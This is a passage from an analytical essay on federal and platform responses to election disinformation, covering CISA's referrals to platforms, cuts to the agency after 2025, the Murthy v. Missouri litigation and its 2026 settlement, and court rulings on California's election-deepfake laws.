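Republicans saw the withdrawal as overdue. In an October 8 letter to Easterly, Republican senators Roger Marshall of Kansas, Bill Hagerty and Eric Schmitt accused CISA of censorship "breathtaking in its scale and scope" (Office of Senator Marshall, 2024). The senators relied mainly on two staff reports from the House Judiciary Committee and Jordan's subcommittee.

Their case centers on "switchboarding," in which CISA passed requests from state and local officials to remove posts on to the platforms. The letter makes these points:

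- CISA and the Election Integrity Partnership flagged posts by Americans as well as by foreigners, so they reached political speech that the First Amendment protects most strongly.
- Leaving the final decision to the companies is no defense, because the Supreme Court has held that the government may not "induce, encourage, or promote" private action that it could not lawfully take itself.
- A senior CISA official testified under oath that the agency knew its referrals would trigger content moderation, and the senators say the official confirmed "a coercive component."
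- CISA added longer and longer disclaimers to its referrals, which the senators take as an admission that it knew it was on weak legal ground.

The senators asked Easterly to confirm in writing that CISA would not resume the practice. She had already told reporters that removing content was "not our role." Accounts differ on when the agency stopped. CyberScoop reported that CISA regularly forwarded complaints until mid-2022, while a CISA spokesperson said the agency had not offered the service for that year's election.

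Jurecic and Lostri call the charge that CISA unjustly censored speech in 2020 "unfounded." They also found that the July 2023 injunction contained quotations from researchers that were apparently taken out of context or made up. But they do not go through the evidence in the House reports, and some of the senators' facts are hard to dispute. The Sharpie rumor was domestic speech, and Jurecic and Lostri describe how officials and researchers reported such rumors to platforms. CyberScoop, a trade publication, also wrote that CISA's earlier work often involved takedowns the agency had requested.

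The main disagreement is over whether CISA pressured companies. According to CyberScoop, CISA told companies in its disclaimers that it would neither reward nor punish them for their decisions. That reads more like permission to refuse than an admission of pressure. Wyman also told Axios that agency lawyers checked flagged posts for First Amendment problems. Still, a company might hesitate to ignore a message from the Department of Homeland Security, despite the disclaimer. Figures on how often CISA forwarded posts and how often the platforms left them up would help, but neither article gives them.

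### The agencies since January 2025

The November article ended with the question of what the government would do if a second "Big Lie" about election fraud took hold in the Republican Party. Trump won four days later, so the question did not arise that year, and since January 2025 he has led the government that would have to respond to such a lie.

CISA was among the first agencies Trump's new administration gutted, according to ProPublica. In March 2025 the administration cut $10 million from two cybersecurity programs, one of which was dedicated to helping state and local election officials, as EI-ISAC had been. OPB's *Big changes to the agency charged with securing elections* (2025) reported that roughly 1,000 CISA employees had lost their jobs. Krebs on Security (2025) described an April 9 memo in which Trump ordered the attorney general to investigate Chris Krebs and called for a review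 of everything CISA had done in the previous six years.

The FBI and ODNI reduced their election work too. *Trump Has Systematically Dismantled Election Security Efforts* reports that Tulsi Gabbard, as director of national intelligence, gutted the Foreign Malign Influence Center, the office behind many of the public warnings in 2024. Trump also forced out the last three members of the Election Assistance Commission, which helps states run elections.

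These cuts bear out the February warning about cybersecurity, although the damage came from the White House rather than from frightened companies. They also suggest that CISA gained little when it stopped contacting platforms about false posts and moved to work that seemed politically safer, because the administration cut that work too.

The government's response to domestic falsehoods was worse than the silence Jurecic and Lostri feared. On January 28, 2026, FBI agents seized more than 650 boxes of ballots and other 2020 election materials in Fulton County, Georgia. WYSU's *The FBI seizure of Georgia 2020 election ballots relies on debunked claims* (2026) found that the search affidavit repeated already disproved claims about the 2020 vote. Parks's *Voting officials fear DHS may actually be a threat to elections* (2026) reported that by June some voting officials saw Homeland Security itself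 as a possible threat to the midterms.

States paid to replace services that CISA used to provide. Minnesota expected to spend about $250,000 on private firms to test its systems for weaknesses. The agency did return to election work that summer, and 85 days before the vote it held a call with state officials, which Landers and Adams describe in *State voting officials join CISA security call with election 85 days away* as one of its first broad efforts to reach them. CISA published a 13-page security plan on September 24, more than a month later than Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin had promised. "For them to come in five weeks before the election, yeah, nice effort," Nevada's secretary of state, Cisco Aguilar, said in Fortune's *Federal cyber agency unveils midterm plan with 40 days to go* (2026).

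Two days before the midterms, CNN reported that US intelligence was tracking efforts by Russia, China and Iran to influence voters, but that the channels for warning election officials were at their weakest since 2016. The report, quoted in Political Wire's *Election Officials Brace for Foreign Threats* (2026), drew on interviews with nearly a dozen election security experts. The November article had at least credited the government with handling foreign threats well, but now this work had weakened too.

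In October, senior Democrats on the congressional intelligence committees were preparing for Trump to blame foreign interference for election results he disliked, according to News From The States' *Dems in Congress say they’re wary Trump won't accept results of election* (2026). They wanted intelligence chiefs to be reachable immediately if he did. A false claim of that kind would come from inside the country but be about a foreign power, so the 2024 division between domestic and foreign would not make clear who should correct it.

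DiMolfetta (2026) reported that evening, in *Election security center reports limited threats as voting glitches fuel fraud claims*, that Election Day had brought only limited threats. That counts against the direst predictions, although weaker channels between agencies and election offices may also have meant that fewer threats came to light. The false claims that spread were domestic. After equipment broke down in New York and Florida, people online accused Democrats, without evidence, of interfering with the vote.

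## What limits on law and platforms does her work identify?

Jurecic identifies two main limits. First, the courts have not said clearly how hard officials may press a platform to remove a post, so cautious agencies may stop talking to platforms altogether. She examined this problem mostly through *Murthy v. Missouri*, the lawsuit behind much of the agencies' withdrawal. Second, although platforms can still remove falsehoods on their own, they have fewer people doing that work than in 2020 and less interest in it.

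### The lawsuit

Missouri and Louisiana sued the Biden administration in May 2022, and five social media users joined them that August. They accused federal officials of jawboning, or pressuring private companies to remove or restrict other people's speech. The posts concerned COVID-19 and the 2020 election, so some of the conduct dated from Trump's first term.

On July 4, 2023, Judge Terry Doughty of the federal court in western Louisiana barred the White House, the FBI, CISA and several other agencies from urging or pressuring platforms to remove protected speech. He made exceptions for criminal voter suppression, national security and foreign interference. Soave (2023), in *Journalists Outraged That a Judge Would Dare Limit Biden's Censorship Powers*, reported that Will Duffield of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, thought the first half of the order read like a ban on all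 contact, while the exceptions were wide enough to allow many of the most controversial messages. For instance, an FBI agent could warn Facebook about a Russian campaign but might break the order by asking it to remove an American's repost.

The Fifth Circuit, the regional appeals court, narrowed the order that September. Officials could not "coerce or significantly encourage" platforms to suppress protected speech, but could otherwise talk to the companies. On October 3 the court extended the narrowed order to CISA, according to a government filing in *Murthy v. Missouri* (2023). The Supreme Court suspended the whole injunction on October 20 and agreed to hear the case. Three justices dissented, according to the docket on SCOTUSblog's *Murthy v. Missouri* page.

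### Doubts about the record

The justices heard argument on March 18, 2024. The next day Jurecic and Matt Perault interviewed Alex Abdo, litigation director of the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, for the episode *Jawboning at the Supreme Court* (Jurecic, Perault and colleagues, 2024).

Jurecic repeatedly raised the facts of the case. Louisiana's lawyer had implied that CISA used a spreadsheet to target Jim Hoft, a plaintiff who runs the right-wing website Gateway Pundit. Jurecic recalled the government's reply that the reports on the spreadsheet came from the Election Integrity Partnership, a private group. She noted Justice Elena Kagan's frustration over whether anyone could trace a particular removal to the government, and asked Abdo if this was "just a weird case."

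The U.S. Supreme Court's majority opinion in *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024) supported her doubts. Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote that many of Doughty's factual findings "unfortunately appear to be clearly erroneous." Doughty had written, for example, that Twitter set up a streamlined process for censorship requests from the White House. The record showed only that an official had asked Twitter to remove an account impersonating Biden's granddaughter, and that Twitter had told him about a portal for similar problems. Barrett also agreed that the Partnership, rather than CISA, had flagged the Gateway Pundit article on the spreadsheet. The spreadsheet did not show whether Twitter had done anything about the article.

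Abdo called the case weird too. Most jawboning suits concern a few specific exchanges, he said, while this one alleged a broad conspiracy across many agencies. But he thought one exchange was probably unconstitutional. White House officials had berated Facebook for leaving up posts that discouraged vaccination, then said they were considering their options. Abdo read that as an implied threat and thought the plaintiffs should perhaps be able to pursue it. Jurecic had also said in her introduction that the legal questions were real, even though the evidence was shaky.

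### Persuasion and coercion

The main precedent is *Bantam Books v. Sullivan*, from 1963. A Rhode Island commission sent book distributors lists of titles it considered objectionable and reminded them that it could recommend prosecution. Police officers usually followed up with a visit. The commission had no power to ban books, but the Supreme Court held that the arrangement was an unlawful system of censorship. Most lower courts have read the case to mean that officials may persuade a company to drop someone else's speech but may not coerce the company into doing so.

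An official who tells a platform that a post gives the wrong election date is clearly persuading, and one who threatens to prosecute the company unless it removes the post is clearly coercing, but most real exchanges fall somewhere between. If only explicit threats counted, Abdo said, the rule would be a "roadmap" for officials who wanted to coerce in other ways. If implied threats count too, a judge has to infer them from context. The large platforms deal with the same government constantly, and a junior employee may hear a threat where Mark Zuckerberg would feel free to refuse. Perault, who used to work at Facebook, added that even without a threat, a platform knows the government might act against it.

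Abdo conceded that the line is a spectrum and that courts would have to decide case by case. He still preferred it to the plaintiffs' rule, which as he understood it would forbid officials even to persuade a platform to remove lawful speech. Perault thought the plaintiffs had conceded officials more freedom than that, including the freedom to share information. As a counterexample to the rule, Abdo cited the George W. Bush administration's effort to persuade the New York Times not to reveal the government's warrantless wiretapping program. The paper held the story for a year. Abdo thought that was too long, but he also thought the government had given the editors information about the security risks that they could not have gotten elsewhere.

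The Knight Institute, Abdo's organization, filed a brief in *Murthy v. Missouri* in support of neither party. According to the Institute's case page, the brief asked the Court to adopt the *Bantam Books* test and to decide the case narrowly. The Fifth Circuit had instead drawn on *Blum v. Yaretsky*, a 1982 nursing-home case about when a private decision counts as the government's. Abdo objected that this is a different question, and warned that a court that treats Facebook as an arm of the state could force it to host speech it doesn't want.

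Jurecic called the doctrine "kind of a mess" but did not propose a test of her own. She criticized the states' lawyers for skipping over the fact that the First Amendment protects much speech about terrorism. Her strongest opinion was that, with an election approaching, it was "really bad" that nobody knew the rules and the government was therefore afraid to act. She added that contact between the agencies and the companies had basically stopped, though the FBI was already resuming some of it.

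### Disclosure

Abdo was attracted to a proposal from Cato that the government disclose its communications with platforms. Officials would find it harder to apply pressure if voters and judges could read their messages. Disclosure would also help the platforms, which can already publish a threatening email but could damage their relationship with the sender by doing so. Under a disclosure law, they would not have to make that choice.

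Perault and Katie Harbath, another former Facebook employee, had explored a version in which the platforms would do the reporting. Perault told Abdo that companies he had spoken to would hesitate for this reason. Jurecic did not say whether she favored either version.

Disclosure would not settle which requests are lawful, and it would be hard to write a disclosure law that covered enough. Some of the harshest White House complaints to Facebook came by telephone, and they are known only because House investigators obtained the company's notes. A law limited to written requests would miss such calls, and one that exposed intelligence about foreign operations would give the FBI a new reason to keep quiet.

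### The ruling and the dissent

The Court ruled for the government, six to three, on June 26, 2024, without deciding whether any official had been coercive. It held that the plaintiffs lacked standing, the personal stake a federal court requires to hear a claim. Because they wanted an order about future conduct, they had to show a substantial risk that a platform would soon restrict at least one of them because of an official named in the suit.

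Barrett found that the plaintiffs had not established standing to sue. The platforms had their own reasons to moderate, and Facebook had expanded its COVID-19 rules in early February 2021, before White House officials began contacting it. Government pressure had largely subsided by the time the individual plaintiffs sued. Jill Hines, a Louisiana activist against vaccine mandates, had the best evidence of past harm but could not show that further harm was likely.

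Abdo had predicted that the government would win, perhaps on standing, and warned that a procedural ruling might leave agencies afraid to resume contact. His warning was partly right, since the FBI resumed contact but CISA did not.

The ruling may offer more guidance than it first appears. Bambauer (2024), in *The Jawboning Cases End with a Bang Disguised by a Whimper*, argues that the justices had to examine the merits to decide standing, because they asked whether pressure had caused any removal. He reads the case alongside *NRA v. Vullo*, which the Court had decided unanimously a few weeks earlier. In that case, the National Rifle Association alleged that a New York regulator had offered to overlook an insurer's violations if the insurer cut ties with gun groups. The justices considered the regulator's authority, what she said and how the companies reacted.

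Alito (2024) applied the same factors in his *Murthy v. Missouri* dissent and thought they all pointed to coercion. The White House had great power over Facebook because the company relied on Section 230, the law that shields platforms from liability for what users post, wanted to avoid antitrust suits, and needed American diplomats to settle a dispute with Europe over data transfers. Officials reminded the company of that power. White House adviser Andy Slavitt wrote that they were "considering our options on what to do about it." The press secretary followed a request for stricter moderation with a reminder that Biden supported antitrust enforcement. In July 2021 Biden said platforms were "killing people," and his communications director said the White House was reviewing Section 230.

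In Alito's account, Facebook then gave way. An employee wrote that continued conflict was unwise "given the bigger fish we have to fry" with the administration, including the European dispute, and in August the company tightened its rules. Alito argued that Hines did not need to connect a particular email to a particular deleted post. She needed to show only that stricter rules were a predictable result of the pressure and that they applied to what she posted. He also argued that the threats did not expire when officials stopped repeating them. He feared that future officials would learn from the decision that a campaign of coercion, if sophisticated enough, "may get by."

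The internal emails are strong evidence that Facebook felt pressure. In August 2024, after the ruling, Zuckerberg told Congress in a letter that the administration had repeatedly pressured his company over COVID-19 posts and that he regretted not objecting more openly. But he also wrote that the decisions were Facebook's own, which is close to Barrett's view. Causation is the harder problem for Alito, because Facebook was restricting Hines before almost all of its contacts with the White House.

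He also wrote little about elections in his dissent, which he deliberately limited to the White House, the Surgeon General's office and Facebook's treatment of COVID-19 posts. Even if he was right, it doesn't follow that CISA or the FBI coerced anyone in the election-rumor work that Jurecic and Lostri defended.

### The 2026 settlement

In *Missouri v. Biden* (2024), the Fifth Circuit threw out what remained of the injunction and sent the case back to Doughty, who let the plaintiffs seek more evidence of standing. Trump then returned to office and declared that his predecessor had censored Americans. Two of the original plaintiffs took jobs in the health agencies they had sued. The remaining parties signed a settlement on March 23, 2026, and Doughty approved it two days later, according to Cowboy State Daily's *Biden-Era Social Media Censorship Lawsuit Ends* (2026).

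The *Consent Decree* from the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Louisiana bars the Surgeon General, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and CISA from threatening platforms with punishment for leaving up protected speech. It lasts ten years and covers only the plaintiffs' own posts on five platforms. The government admits nothing in the decree, and the agencies may still tell a company that a post is false.

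Missouri's attorney general nevertheless announced in a press release, *Missouri Leads In First Amendment Victory*, that the agreement protects "the speech of the American people." DiResta (2026), in *What the Murthy v. Missouri and Daily Wire Consent Decrees Do—and Don't—Establish*, objects that no court found that a censorship regime had existed. She argues that settlements normally come from opponents who each give something up, but here the government wanted to lose. DiResta is not neutral, since she helped lead Stanford's part in the Election Integrity Partnership, but the text of the decree supports her.

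The decree does not bind the White House, whose conduct was the basis of Alito's dissent, or the Justice Department. In October 2025 Attorney General Pam Bondi said her department had demanded that Apple remove ICEBlock, an app for reporting sightings of immigration agents, and Apple removed it. The decree would not prevent a similar demand. In 2024 Perault asked whether people comfortable with Biden's requests might want a stronger rule if Trump won. Abdo thought they might, and said the country needed a rule that both parties could accept, which it still lacks.

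### What the platforms stopped doing

None of this law requires a platform to keep falsehoods up or take them down. In October 2023, Jurecic discussed the platforms' own choices with Dean Jackson, who had studied social media's role in the January 6 attack for the House committee. Lawfare's introduction to *The Crisis Facing Efforts to Counter Election Disinformation* (Jurecic, Jackson and Patja, 2023) suggests that platforms were "arguably in a worse position" to counter falsehoods than in 2020.

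The interview concerned *Seismic Shifts* (Jackson, Adler and colleagues, 2023), a report for the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights nonprofit. The report drew on 31 interviews with current and former technology company employees, researchers and advocates. Many interviewees said that platforms had responded slowly and inconsistently to reports of falsehoods even before the industry's layoffs, and had since become worse. Contacts at the companies left and no one replaced them. Some researchers had also come to resent doing free work for very rich companies.

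Most of the interviewees were anonymous, and many worked in a field that the cuts had hurt, but the companies' public decisions support their account. YouTube announced in June 2023 that it would stop removing false claims that fraud had changed the 2020 result. Elon Musk confirmed that September that X had cut election integrity staff. X also ended the free data access that many researchers relied on, and in August 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool for following how posts spread on Facebook and Instagram. Jurecic worried about the loss of such data, without which outsiders can't easily tell whether a platform's weaker rules are doing harm.

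Jackson and colleagues predicted that the 2024 election would be the most vulnerable to political disinformation in eight years. The result did not really test this, because the candidate who had falsely claimed fraud in 2020 won. Still, X's slow removal of the Georgia video was not the only sign of weakness. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, an advocacy group that X had sued, studied 283 misleading election posts on X for which users had written accurate corrections. X had not shown the correction to all users on 209 of them. The group chose the posts itself, so the share may be lower across the platform.

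Meta has since adopted a similar system. In January 2025 it announced that it would end its U.S. fact-checking program and let users write the notes instead. When a reporter asked Trump whether Zuckerberg was responding to his past threats, Trump answered, "Probably." In September 2025 YouTube said it would let creators banned under its discontinued election and COVID-19 rules apply to return. The 2026 midterms were the first national elections after both changes.

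*Seismic Shifts* recommends that platforms rebuild their staffs and give researchers more data, and that advocates focus on the relatively few accounts responsible for many of the most viral falsehoods. The last idea fits Jurecic's 2020 article with Schulz, in which prominent politicians posted the fakes. It may also be the hardest to carry out, because companies have the most reason to fear those users.

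### Laws against election deepfakes

If platforms will not act, a state might try to ban deepfakes, as California did in September 2024 with AB 2839. The law prohibited people from knowingly distributing, with malice, materially deceptive images, audio or video about candidates and elections in the 120 days before a vote, and it allowed parody only with a label.

Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody advertisement imitating Kamala Harris's voice, challenged the law in *Kohls v. Bonta*. Judge John Mendez of the federal court in Sacramento blocked most of it in October 2024 and struck it down in August 2025.

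Mendez started from the principle that the First Amendment has no general exception for lies, which the Supreme Court recognized in *United States v. Alvarez* in 2012. A state may punish some kinds of falsehood, such as defamation and fraud, but AB 2839 also covered content likely to harm a candidate's "electoral prospects" even when it was not defamatory. Because the law singled out speech by its content, California had to show that it had chosen the least restrictive way of protecting elections. He thought it had not, since people could answer a deceptive video with more speech. The required label was also a problem, because its type had to be so large that it would have filled the screen on Kohls's video.

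Mendez also blocked a companion law, AB 2655, which required large platforms to remove or label certain election deepfakes. He held that it conflicted with Section 230, so he did not need to decide whether it violated the First Amendment.

Jurecic's own proposal mostly avoids these legal limits. In 2019 she, Chesney and Citron asked platforms to adopt rules against deceptive video, which private companies are free to do. States have more room to regulate fakes that mislead people about how to vote. In 2018 the Supreme Court said it did not doubt that states could prohibit messages intended to mislead voters about voting requirements and procedures. A narrow law of that kind, similar to the ban on voter suppression that Brennen and Perault recommended, might cover a robocall that gives the wrong election date. It would not cover the Talarico ad, which was not about how to vote.
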